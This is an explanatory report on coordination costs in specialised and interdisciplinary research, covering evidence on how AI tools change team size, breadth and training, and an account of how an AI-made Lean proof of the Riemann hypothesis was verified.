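Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how finely people divide their work. A village, for example, has too few patients to support a heart surgeon. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1994) argue that the cost of coordinating specialists is usually the tighter limit. A large city has many paediatricians with nearly the same skills, so each could specialise in a few diseases and still have enough patients. Most don't, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several narrow specialists to find out. Doctors do specialise in children's cancers and liver diseases, which take much more knowledge to detect and treat.

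In Becker and Murphy's model, a team is everyone whose specialised work goes into a product, even if they work for different firms. Each member of a team of n people performs 1/n of the tasks. Output per member, after subtracting coordination cost, is

y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β

(These Greek letters are unrelated to those in Jones's model.) The first term is the team's output per member. It rises with general knowledge, H, and technology, A, and with team size, because people get better at tasks they concentrate on. The second term is the coordination cost per member. It includes misunderstandings, but also shirking and disputes over pay, which get worse as more people share the proceeds. Becker and Murphy assume that β is larger than θ, so coordination cost eventually grows faster than the benefits of specialising.

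For example, suppose that A·H^γ is 60, λ is 10, θ is 1/2 and β is 1.

| Team size | Output per member | Coordination cost per member | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| 9 | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 16 | 240 | 160 | 80 |
| 36 | 360 | 360 | 0 |

The best size is nine. If growing knowledge raised A·H^γ from 60 to 80, the best size would become 16, and each member would have 160 left. If knowledge stayed the same but the coordination cost at each size fell by a quarter, the best size would also be 16, and each member would have 120 left.

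At the best team size, coordination uses up a share θ/β of output, which is half in this example. Easier coordination does not reduce that share, because teams respond by dividing the work more finely. A society could therefore become much better at coordinating specialists, and richer for it, while still using the same share of its output on coordination. The share is constant only because of the formula used here, but people plausibly do specialise more when experts in other subjects are easy to consult.

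In Becker and Murphy's model, specialists are more productive, and the harm comes from having to combine their work. Jones's basic model assumes almost the opposite, that specialists are less creative but can combine their work without loss. Both models predict that people will specialise more as knowledge grows, so evidence of specialisation can't show whether narrow expertise or the need to combine it does more harm.

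Becker and Murphy support their argument with examples rather than measurements. In Smith's most famous example, a pin factory, each worker performed one step. England had several such factories, which could have merged and divided the steps further if market size had been the only limit. But Becker and Murphy accept that either market size or coordination costs could explain many of the examples. Specialists may cluster in cities because cities have more customers or because people who live close together can coordinate more easily.

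### Projects that involve several universities

Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, measured coordination more directly. They studied 491 research collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation and asked what each had achieved, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects did better when the investigators clearly divided responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge to one another. Projects with more universities did less of this and achieved less, and the shortage of coordination statistically explained the link between the number of universities and the outcomes.

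That does not prove that more coordination would have saved the weaker projects, because investigators may have stopped holding meetings when their project was already failing. Still, it makes sense that people who rarely meet have more trouble working together. In the talk *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, Cummings (2010) listed several effects of distance that earlier research had found, including less informal conversation, less awareness of colleagues' work and longer delays.

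The two researchers had found no such difference by number of disciplines in an earlier study of 62 collaborations from 1998 and 1999. According to the abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but projects whose leaders came from more universities reported fewer.

This is the best evidence that institutions and distance, rather than differences between fields, cause much of the trouble. But the investigators reported their own outcomes, and every project had already won a grant, so reviewers had probably rejected many combinations of disciplines that looked unworkable.

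Differences between universities can hinder collaboration even when the researchers understand one another. Cummings was beginning to study differences in which journals count as the best, who is listed as first author, whether promotion committees reward interdisciplinary work, and when people teach. Two colleagues with different teaching schedules, for instance, may have no free term in common.

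### Scientists who combine distant fields

Disciplines matter more in research on individual careers. *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) describes a study by Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko of about 900 scientists and their 30,000 articles. They scored each article by the average distance between the fields of two references picked at random, so an article that draws equally on chemical engineering and anthropology scores much higher than one that draws on chemical and civil engineering.

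Scientists with higher interdisciplinarity scores were cited more but published less. The estimates imply that someone at the 80th percentile would publish 24 articles over a career and receive 297 citations, compared with 26 articles and 253 citations for someone at the 20th percentile. Individual scientists also published fewer articles in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the lower output is unlikely to arise only because less productive people prefer this kind of research.

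Two fewer articles out of 26 is a small loss, and more citations may well make up for it. But the sample leaves out people who tried to combine two fields and never published anything. All the scientists in it also belonged to university research centres with industrial partners, where they may have had more help than usual.

Several details suggest that the loss of output comes from combining the knowledge. Citing many fields reduced output only when the fields were far apart. Scientists who published in several disciplines but kept each article within one of them were more productive than average. The loss was also smaller for people who kept working with the same coauthors, and it largely disappeared in fields where interdisciplinary research was already common.

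Leahey and her colleagues also asked some of the scientists about a recent joint paper. Those on interdisciplinary teams reported less clear communication and more difficulty generating ideas. But the survey covered only 68 papers, and the differences were either borderline or not statistically significant.

They found no sign that journals were the obstacle. Interdisciplinary articles did not spend longer under review, and the working papers scientists had posted online that later appeared in journals were more interdisciplinary than those that didn't. The first comparison included only articles accepted by two journals, so it could not detect a higher rejection rate for interdisciplinary work. The second is more convincing, though it covers only a few dozen of the scientists.

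### Rewards for staying put

Researchers can also combine fields by moving from one to another. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hill and colleagues measured how far new papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work. They found that the further people moved, the less impact their new work had, and they call this decline the pivot penalty. The burden of knowledge would lead us to expect it, because someone who moves to a distant field has to learn what researchers there already know.

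A newcomer also lacks a reputation and friends in the field, which could lower her citations even if her work is just as good. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised its data but raised other possible explanations (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). Recognition may come later for people who change direction, and journals' preferences may have changed over time. The reviewer also questioned measuring moves by journals rather than fields, since a scientist can start publishing in different journals without changing her subject much.

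Specialists do well by comparison. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* followed the same researchers over time and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation was associated with 25.7 percent more citations per paper. The advantage shrank over researchers' careers but never became a disadvantage.

This can be consistent with Leahey's finding that interdisciplinary scientists are cited more, because the two studies measure different things. A biologist who has studied one protein for 20 years is highly specialised, but her papers can still draw on chemistry, physics and statistics. The findings would both hold if the most successful approach is to stay with one problem and bring in whatever knowledge it needs. That approach suits a researcher with a well-chosen problem, but offers less to someone whose job is to compare results from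 many fields, because she has no narrow topic to build a reputation on.

### What happens when a collaborator dies

People choose their collaborators, which makes it hard to tell what the collaboration itself contributes. Si and Wang (2026) addressed this with a natural experiment in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*. They identified 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and tracked their coauthors' output before and after the deaths. The data covered 9,263 pairs.

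Si and Wang measured the "cognitive distance" within each pair by comparing the journals in which the two people published. Two journals are close if they tend to cite the same journals. Si and Wang left out the pair's joint papers so that working together would not alone make two people look similar. They divided the coauthors into a close group (the nearest 40 percent), a middle group (the next 45 percent) and a distant group (the remaining 15 percent).

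| After the death, compared with the middle group | Close coauthors | Distant coauthors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 11.1% fewer | 13.5% fewer |
| Papers weighted by journal impact | 18.3% lower | no clear difference |
| Papers in the most cited 15% | 10.6% fewer | no clear difference |

The middle group's own output hardly changed. The results for the number of papers held when Si and Wang excluded papers coauthored with the deceased scientist, so the survivors' losses were not limited to joint papers.

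Their explanation is that close collaborators exchange detailed knowledge that is hard to write down and especially important for outstanding papers, while distant collaborators provide expertise the survivor lacks and can't easily replace. On this account, losing a distant partner ends some projects but has little effect on the survivor's best work, which depends on people who know the same subject.

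Si and Wang conclude that a moderate distance offers the best balance between the two benefits, but the small loss among coauthors at that distance doesn't show this. Those coauthors may have coped well because the person who died had contributed little to their work, or because they could find a replacement. The paper's own model treats the loss as a measure of what the deceased partner had contributed, which would make partners at a moderate distance the least valuable. The experiment is better evidence about which partners are hard to replace than about whom researchers should work with.

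The difference between the middle and distant groups is also uncertain. Si and Wang chose the boundaries between groups after looking at the data, although other boundaries gave similar results. A stricter test of whether losses are largest at both extremes was inconclusive. Because everyone in the study published in the life sciences, the results may not apply to an engineer working with an anthropologist.

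Even with these doubts, the finding suggests that a team cannot treat distant experts as interchangeable suppliers. If survivors could have hired an equally useful expert from the same field, their output should have recovered quickly. They probably also lost the collaborator's experience of working with them.

### Interdisciplinary proposals win fewer grants

Interdisciplinary research has more trouble getting funded, though it may have no special trouble getting published in journals. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to a large Australian grant programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants had to choose their fields from a list of 1,238 research codes and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues used these percentages to score every proposal from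 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even split between very distant fields. They borrowed the formula from ecologists, who use it to measure how distantly related the species in an area are and how even their numbers are.

On the fitted curve, a proposal with an interdisciplinarity score of 0 has a 20.5 percent chance of success, and one with a score of 1 has a 14.7 percent chance. The most interdisciplinary proposals were therefore a little over a quarter less likely to succeed. The pattern appeared in nearly all fields and remained after allowing for the type of university. Proposals with more lead investigators did slightly better, so reviewers don't seem to have objected to collaboration itself.

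One explanation for why interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded is that reviewers may not understand all the fields involved. A panel of chemists, for example, may be unable to judge the economics in a proposal and so prefer one they fully understand. Bammer's *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded* adds that specialists may not know how to judge the plan for combining the fields. A chemist and an economist could each approve their own part of a project without noticing that the parts don't fit together.

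The reviewers may also have been right. Bromham and colleagues did not measure the quality of the proposals, and they acknowledge that interdisciplinary ones may be less focused or weaker on average. Unlike a journal, which judges finished work, a grant panel has to predict whether a team will finish. If combining distant fields slows researchers down, as Leahey found, a well-informed panel would take that into account.

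Comparing what funded projects later achieved could help settle whether panels judged interdisciplinary proposals fairly. If panels held these proposals to a higher standard, the few that succeeded should outperform other funded projects rather than do about equally well.

### Careers and credit

Even a successful interdisciplinary project can be a poor career move. Departments usually hire and promote people within a field, and many rely on rankings of that field's journals. An economist who helps design a cancer trial may be the fifth of twelve authors on a paper in a medical journal that her department does not rank. Her colleagues then have to judge her contribution to research they can't evaluate.

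Economists have only fairly recently had to deal with the difficulty of telling who contributed what to joint work. Fewer than one in five economics articles had more than one author in 1960, compared with about three quarters today, according to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*. Jones said on the podcast that when individual contributions are hard to identify, tenure decisions can become more complicated and grants harder to win. Jones also argues that unclear credit can make bias worse, because people who don't know who did the work can fall back on their assumptions about who is likely to have done it.

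He recommends that economists learn from the hard sciences, which have relied on teams for longer. In many laboratory sciences, the first author did most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory, and journals often print a statement of what each person did. Economists traditionally list authors alphabetically. A team of economists and laboratory scientists therefore has to agree what the order of names means, and readers in one of the fields may still misinterpret it.

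Credit affects which projects researchers attempt as well as how they divide the rewards. Suppose a project would be worth $100,000 to science and needs two specialists, each of whom would have to put in $40,000 worth of time and effort. If each specialist's department would credit her with only a third of the project's value, about $33,000, neither has a reason to start, even though the project is worth more than the $80,000 it would cost them together. Clear records of who did what, or a promotion committee that accepted such work, could change their decision even if the research were just as difficult.

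### Which costs could reform remove?

People could change how institutions assign credit, schedule teaching and choose review panels. It is harder to say whether they could also remove differences in language and standards of evidence. A biologist may use "model" to mean a mouse while a statistician means a set of equations, but a team can clear up that confusion in an afternoon. Standards of evidence are more difficult to reconcile. Particle physicists demand far stronger statistical evidence for a discovery than psychologists do, partly because they can record billions of collisions while psychologists have to recruit people. A single threshold would either let in false discoveries in physics or rule out most of psychology, so someone who combines results from the two fields has to understand why their standards differ.

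Of the difficulties in combining disciplines, the need to learn another field comes most clearly from the knowledge itself. One solution is for the same person to train in both fields. Becker and Murphy point out that this has become common in law and economics but is much rarer in health economics, because a medical degree takes a far larger investment than a law degree. As knowledge grows, training in both fields may become rare for more pairs of fields for the same reason.

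Specialists can sometimes avoid learning about one another's work by agreeing in advance on what each will supply. If Shima had known the standard chip packages, he could have designed his chips to fit them without understanding Intel's manufacturing process. Standards like these work well when people know which parts they need, so they are less useful at the start of a research project, when the team is still finding that out.

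Researchers have tested few remedies, mostly by comparing projects rather than running experiments. In the study of 62 collaborations, bringing distant colleagues together in person only slightly reduced the harm from involving several universities. In the larger study, projects that divided up responsibilities and shared knowledge had better results. Leahey's finding about repeated collaboration suggests that funders could get more from supporting the same team for longer, although teams that work well together are also more likely to stay together.

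Bromham and colleagues suggest using their score to identify highly interdisciplinary proposals and send them to reviewers with experience of several fields. A funder could test this by randomly assigning such proposals to either these reviewers or ordinary ones, then comparing the results of the projects each group recommended.

Replacing a human specialist with a narrow AI tool would avoid some of these difficulties, because a tool has no teaching schedule and needs no share of the credit. But its user could no longer rely on a colleague who had spent years learning to explain the results to her.

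## Do AI tools let researchers work more broadly or in smaller teams?

A tool that does a specialist's job can let people work in fields they never trained in. The clearest example is a video game camera that opened up motion sensing to researchers in other areas. The effect on team size is less clear, because papers that use AI have fewer authors than other papers, but research proposals that use it involve larger teams. It is also unclear whether people who leave specialist work to a machine will still learn enough to judge the results.

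### A games camera that replaced a specialist skill

In November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a camera that let people control Xbox games by moving their bodies. A week later, a Spanish student won a race to write software that connected it to other devices. Researchers soon began using the Kinect. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) examines how it changed their work.

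Before the Kinect, getting a computer to track movement in three dimensions required specialist programming. With ordinary cameras, the software had to work out depth from flat images, for instance by using the known sizes of objects. Cameras that measured depth directly cost $10,000 to $20,000, and researchers still had to write code to clean up their low-resolution output. The Kinect cost $150, and a novice could use its data without any of this programming. However, it did only this one job and worked poorly in bright sunlight.

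In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis (2018) found that teams had less need for motion-sensing specialists once the Kinect could supply motion data. Specialists from other areas joined instead, by collaborating with generalists. Somebody still had to see how another field could use the data, and people with broad knowledge were well placed to do that.

When Soviet mathematics became available, by contrast, specialists did best in the areas it affected most. The difference may arise because people must understand a new theorem to use it, whereas they could use the Kinect without knowing how it measured depth. If so, narrow AI tools should help generalists more when the results are easy to use, and specialists more when they are not.

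Furman and Teodoridis used papers in electrical engineering and computer science from the four years before and after the launch. They compared researchers who worked on motion sensing with others who had similar numbers of publications and coauthors and a similar range of topics. After the launch, the motion-sensing researchers published more, on more varied topics, and moved further from their earlier work. The effects were largest for people new to the area. One newcomer, who had worked on sound waves, began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants.

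Part of this result is true by definition, because Furman and Teodoridis counted as newcomers the people who started publishing on motion sensing after the launch, all of whom had taken up a new topic. But the newcomers also produced more work that did not directly involve motion sensing, which the definition does not explain. The low price may have mattered too, especially to newcomers who would not have bought a $10,000 camera just to try an idea.

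### More papers on fewer topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied AI use in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* published the work in 2026. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts whether a paper used AI, and it identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent. Most of the period came before chatbots, so the results mainly concern older tools, such as neural networks that classify images.

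Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Their teams were smaller, and juniors who used AI became leaders sooner. (A junior here is someone who has not yet led a project as a paper's last author.)

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years before a junior leads a project | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Juniors per paper | 1.99 | 2.89 |
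| Established scientists per paper | 3.58 | 4.01 |
| All authors per paper | 5.57 | 6.90 |

AI probably did not triple anyone's output. Hao and colleagues could identify AI users only from their papers, and someone who writes 30 papers has more chances to include AI in one of them than someone who writes three. The advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

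Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that places papers on similar subjects close together in a mathematical space. They compared how widely random batches of AI papers and of other papers spread across that space. The AI batches typically spread 4.63 percent less widely, and the pattern appeared in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, so more researchers may have been working on similar problems without building on each other's results.

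Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. Areas with more data attracted more AI research, while a topic's funding priority and earlier impact made almost no difference. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help more in data-rich biology than in parts of physics where progress depends on a few puzzling observations.

AI papers are too small a share of the total for the comparison to show that science as a whole covers 4.63 percent less ground. If they add to the research people would have done anyway, the overall range may not have shrunk at all. The software may also rate papers that share a method as similar because they use the same vocabulary. Few people would conclude that electron microscopes had narrowed science if papers that use them clustered in the same way.

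Still, individual scientists can become broader even as the range of topics they collectively study narrows. Suppose ten scientists from ten different fields all start using the Kinect to detect seizures. Each has become broader, but their new papers are more alike than their old ones. This matters for integration because someone who wants to combine results from many fields needs people to keep working in the fields with little data.

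### Smaller papers, larger projects

The finding that AI papers have 19 percent fewer authors seems to conflict with the results Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*. They examined successful and unsuccessful proposals to a large international funding agency and found that projects using AI had larger teams, planned a wider range of tasks and devoted more of their resources to people. Research outcomes improved only modestly in the short run, and mostly among the best projects.

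Both findings can be true because the number of people on a project can differ from the number of authors on a paper. A project with 12 people might produce four papers with five authors each, while one with eight people produces a single paper that lists them all. The kind of work also differs. A team that adds AI to a laboratory study may need to hire someone who understands AI, but a paper that uses AI to analyse existing data may not need anyone to do laboratory work.

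*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that AI moves effort between research tasks and adds checking, without reducing total labour. Hosseinioun and colleagues found that AI projects involved more idea generation and experimentation, which suggests that teams used AI to attempt more rather than to do the same work with fewer people.

Chatbots may have reduced the need for some coauthors. In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the text in 144,930 papers showed signs of AI editing. Among papers in PLoS journals published after ChatGPT's release, those with strong signs averaged 5.81 authors, compared with 6.07 for similar papers with weaker signs. In Nature journals, the difference was about the same size but could have been due to chance.

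This 4 percent difference is what we might expect if AI replaced an occasional colleague who helped with the writing. But Zhang and colleagues measured writing style, which also varies with authors' command of English and their use of professional editors. They also left out single-author papers, so they could not detect researchers who no longer need any coauthors. They mention recent research that found single-author papers becoming more common again in several disciplines.

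### Why teams might grow and then shrink

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, offers a model in which AI first enlarges research teams and later shrinks them. A laboratory has a leader, who chooses the direction and evaluates results, and members, who do tasks such as writing code and running experiments. Its output is

output = C^(1−β) · X^β

C is the leader's judgement and X is the amount of work the laboratory carries out. (This β is unrelated to the earlier ones.) If β is 0.6, doubling the work raises output by only about 52 percent, because the leader spreads the same attention over more work.

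AI takes over a share s of the tasks and does each for a fraction r of what a person would cost. The cost of a unit of work, compared with its cost before AI, is therefore 1 − (1 − r)s. Cheaper work makes a larger laboratory worthwhile, but people do only a share 1 − s of it. Putting the two effects together, the number of members, as a multiple of the number before AI, is

members = (1 − s) / (1 − (1 − r)s)^(1/(1−β))

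The table shows this calculation for β = 0.6 and r = 0.10, where an r of 0.10 means that AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs.

| Share of tasks automated | Amount of work | Number of members |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 93% | 88 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

At first, automating 1 percent of the tasks cuts costs by 0.9 percent. That makes the laboratory expand by about 2.25 percent, which more than makes up for the tasks that members lose. Near full automation, members do so little of the work that losing another percentage point is a large proportional loss. The number of members peaks when the two effects balance, which happens at

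s* = (β − r) / (β(1 − r))

With the values in the table, the team is largest when AI does 0.5/0.54, or about 93 percent, of the tasks. Team size never has more than one peak, and if r is at least as large as β, the team shrinks from the start. Cheaper AI delays the peak. If AI cost only a hundredth as much as a person, the team would keep growing until AI did more than 99 percent of the tasks.

Some tasks may need a person no matter how good the software becomes. If these make up more than about 7 percent of the work, AI never reaches the 93 percent mark, and the team grows until AI has taken over every task it can do. Fourie estimated this share by scoring 3,600 abstracts from 30 fields for physical work, such as handling samples. The scores ran from zero in algebra and theoretical computer science to more than 0.9 in organic chemistry, and only seven fields fell below the 7 percent threshold.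 In a field where half the tasks need a person, the team would end up 2.2 times its original size. The model implies that AI will permanently enlarge teams in most sciences, and that one-person laboratories will appear first in fields like algebra.

The laboratory in the table needs a larger budget to grow. At the peak, it spends almost 15 times as much as before AI. If its budget stayed fixed, the number of members would fall from the start, by about 9 percent when AI did half the tasks and by about 47 percent when it did nine tenths. Companies can often raise money for a more productive laboratory, but a university group with a fixed grant may hire fewer people.

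In the model, a leader who used to direct four people would also direct 26 at the peak and be responsible for 88 times as much work. The leader's limited attention makes each extra unit of work less valuable, but the model doesn't include AI mistakes that slip through and damage the rest of the work. If it did, the limit on how much one person can review might stop the laboratory's growth long before the 93 percent mark.

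Finally, team members in the model supply labour, not knowledge the leader lacks. In Jones's account, innovators need teammates because nobody knows enough to carry out a broad idea alone. AI that only reduced the labour needed for routine work would not remove that need.

### Too early to see an effect

Fourie then looked for changes in team size among 2,279 lead researchers, using 36,186 of their preprints. If the model is right, teams in less physical research should grow faster at first, because AI can do more of their work. He found no such difference through December 2025, or in provisional figures up to June 2026.

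Fourie thinks it was too early to see a change in author numbers. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20 percent regularly used coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision), and use had begun to surge in late December 2025. Because researchers form teams well before they post papers, he does not expect a change until the second half of 2026 at the earliest.

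This explanation is reasonable, but it means the data don't yet support the model either, because a model in which AI had no effect on team size would fit them just as well.

Fourie does make a testable prediction. For fields in which AI can do every task, his central estimate is that team size will peak in early 2027 if researchers adopt AI as soon as it is capable, or in mid-2028 if adoption takes longer. He plans to check the prediction in algebra and theoretical computer science in 2030, after confirming that AI does enough of the work there. The dates rely on a rough conversion from AI's performance on software tasks to its performance on research tasks, and they assume nearly complete adoption. If adoption levels off between 80 and 100 percent, the chance of a peak in his model is only about even.

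### One developer instead of four

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a software project in which AI replaced most of a team. Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, needed a digital signature system for people without accounts and had planned about 18 weeks of work for four people. One engineer built it with AI agents in about nine weeks, in August and September 2025.

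One agent turned the business requirements into a list of features, and another used the bank's existing code to write detailed specifications. Two more wrote and tested the software. The engineer closely supervised the code for business rules and left routine connections and infrastructure to an agent working on its own. The engineer accepted 90 percent of the AI's code without structural changes, and testers found one defect before release. Staff costs were R$60,000 instead of the planned R$492,000, and the AI tools cost at most another R$7,000.

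Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the time saved to easier coordination rather than faster coding. The engineer could resolve questions with an agent in minutes instead of waiting days for specialists to meet. Becker and Murphy's model predicts that easier coordination leads people to specialise more finely, but here one person took on more roles. The difference is that the agents also supplied the specialist skills.

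The agents had the most trouble with undocumented requirements, including many about how other software had to behave to work with the bank's older systems. When the engineer left one of these requirements out of a specification, the agents wrote code that violated it, and fixing the code took more effort than writing a fuller specification would have. The engineer could recognise many of these mistakes thanks to eight years of professional experience, four of them with the bank's systems.

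An accessibility specialist still approved each feature, and a human reviewer tested the system before release. A piece of work continued to take 15 to 20 days even as the engineer became more productive, because it had to wait for these approvals.

The case has serious limits as evidence. The engineer was one of the researchers, and the researchers compared the project with the team's past work rather than with a second team building the same system. Their figures for effort are inconsistent. They report that hours per unit of work fell 51 percent, from 8.93 to 2.2, but that is a fall of 75 percent. Elsewhere they give 0.46 hours. The reports of a shorter schedule and a smaller team are easier to trust. Today's models are much more capable than those of 2025, so agents could probably do more of the work now.

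Vilas Boas and colleagues suggest teams of two engineers who both understand the whole system, with occasional help from a product strategist, though they have not tested this arrangement. They do not recommend one-person teams in general, because nobody else would have understood the whole system if the engineer had left. They also found that engineers broad enough to direct all the agents were scarcer than the tools. The bank needed an integrator with broad skills who also knew its systems from the inside.

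### Where would the judgement come from?

The engineer had learned the bank's systems by working on them. If agents do that work from now on, the next engineer may never gain the same knowledge. Fourie worries about a similar loss in research. Junior members of a laboratory may develop judgement by doing the tasks that AI takes over, so automating those tasks could leave fewer people able to lead one. He cites *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar model the more general problem of AI replacing human learning.

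Fourie's formula gives a rough idea of how far people's judgement could fall before it cancelled the gain from automation. Once a laboratory has adjusted its size, its output is proportional to the leader's judgement. With half the tasks automated, the laboratory in the table produces about 2.5 times as much as before, so judgement would have to fall by about 59 percent to cancel the gain. A smaller fall may be enough, because the formula only counts the good work lost through poor judgement, and a leader with poor judgement may also publish false results that mislead other people.

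The figures from Hao and colleagues are consistent with the worry but don't confirm it. Papers that used AI had 31 percent fewer junior researchers, which could mean fewer places to train. Juniors who used AI also became leaders 1.4 years sooner, but they may have either learned faster or started leading with less practice.

*When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 152 software professionals and found that those who used AI more discerningly also consulted their colleagues more about specialist matters. So AI does not have to displace the conversations in which people learn from one another. But the correlation may arise because people who like to learn do more of both. The earlier research that the paper reviews also lists fewer chances for mentoring and weaker critical thinking among the drawbacks of AI tools.

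Losing a skill is not always harmful. Furman and Teodoridis point out that statistical software spares researchers from inverting matrices, which they would otherwise have to learn or leave to a collaborator. A biologist who can't invert a matrix can still judge a statistical result if she knows what the method assumes about her data, and she can learn that from a course. But no course could have taught the undocumented behaviour of the bank's old systems, so junior staff may still need to do some of the work themselves, even when an agent could do it faster.

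## What happens when machines prove theorems faster than people can understand them?

A computer can check a mathematical proof that nobody understands. Once it has settled whether the result is correct, people only have to understand it, so mathematics is the clearest test of how well they keep up with machines. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted within a day an AI-made proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the subject's most famous open problem. Two weeks later, the readable accounts of it still had a large gap. But people absorbed some of the year's other AI results within days.

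General models such as Anthropic's Claude produced these results. The results are therefore evidence of how fast people absorb correct mathematics, not of what narrow tools can do.

### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written so that a computer can check every step. Many mathematicians write them in a language called Lean. Each step must follow by fixed rules of logic from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks these rules. Mathematicians can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean.

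The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function is zero. If someone mistakenly defined the zeta function as a function that is never zero, the hypothesis would be trivially true and the proof would be worthless. People therefore still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, but they can leave checking the proof to the computer.

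### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on one line in the complex plane, where the real part is 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that this function encodes the prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the count of primes up to any given number stays as close as it can to its expected value.

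In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model tried to prove the hypothesis and reached a weaker result. It raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic reported that Claude offered to write the paper, and that two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied it to understand the argument. The company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

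On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which also covered the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for a family of related functions. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper that a mathematician could read. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

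Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. He started from a known method for proving a similar statement in a simpler setting, and steered Claude towards a way of adapting it to the prime numbers. Claude then moved well ahead of him. He says he has little mastery of one branch of mathematics that the proof relies on, so even he could not explain all of it.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few mathematicians can have learned all of that, so the burden of knowledge affects people who want to understand the proof, just as it would have affected anyone trying to find it alone.

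Checking the proof took much less expertise. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four things to check in any AI-made Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that this proof passed all four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

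All this took about a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker processed the whole proof in 28 minutes.

Reports of the proof's page count are less reliable. In his announcement, Alpöge mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he said was too unreadable to post. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he called that number a joke three days later, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that most of the material was probably unnecessary. Outsiders can't check either figure, because he released only the Lean code.

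### How the proof works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components. It summarises them as one hard estimate followed by two steps that mathematicians understand well.

The estimate shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below x raised to a power only slightly greater than 1/2. This holds for x in a suitable range, which can start as far out as we like.

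The next step is to show that a misplaced zero would exceed this ceiling. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would add to the sum a wave that grows like x^0.6. When x is 10^20, x^0.6 is 10^12, while the square root of x is 10^10. Leaving constants aside, the wave is a hundred times too large, so no such zero can exist. The same reasoning excludes every zero to the right of the line, though the closer a zero is to the line, the larger x must be before its wave exceeds the ceiling.

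The last step uses a symmetry that Riemann already knew. Every zero to the left of the line has a mirror image to the right. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left either.

The ceiling is the hard part to prove. The proof uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. When x is 10^20, such a chain has about ten billion lifts. The proof also uses results about Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of solutions to equations. The guide's three-sentence summary gives a mathematician some idea of the plan, but not enough to rebuild the argument.

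### The first two weeks of digestion

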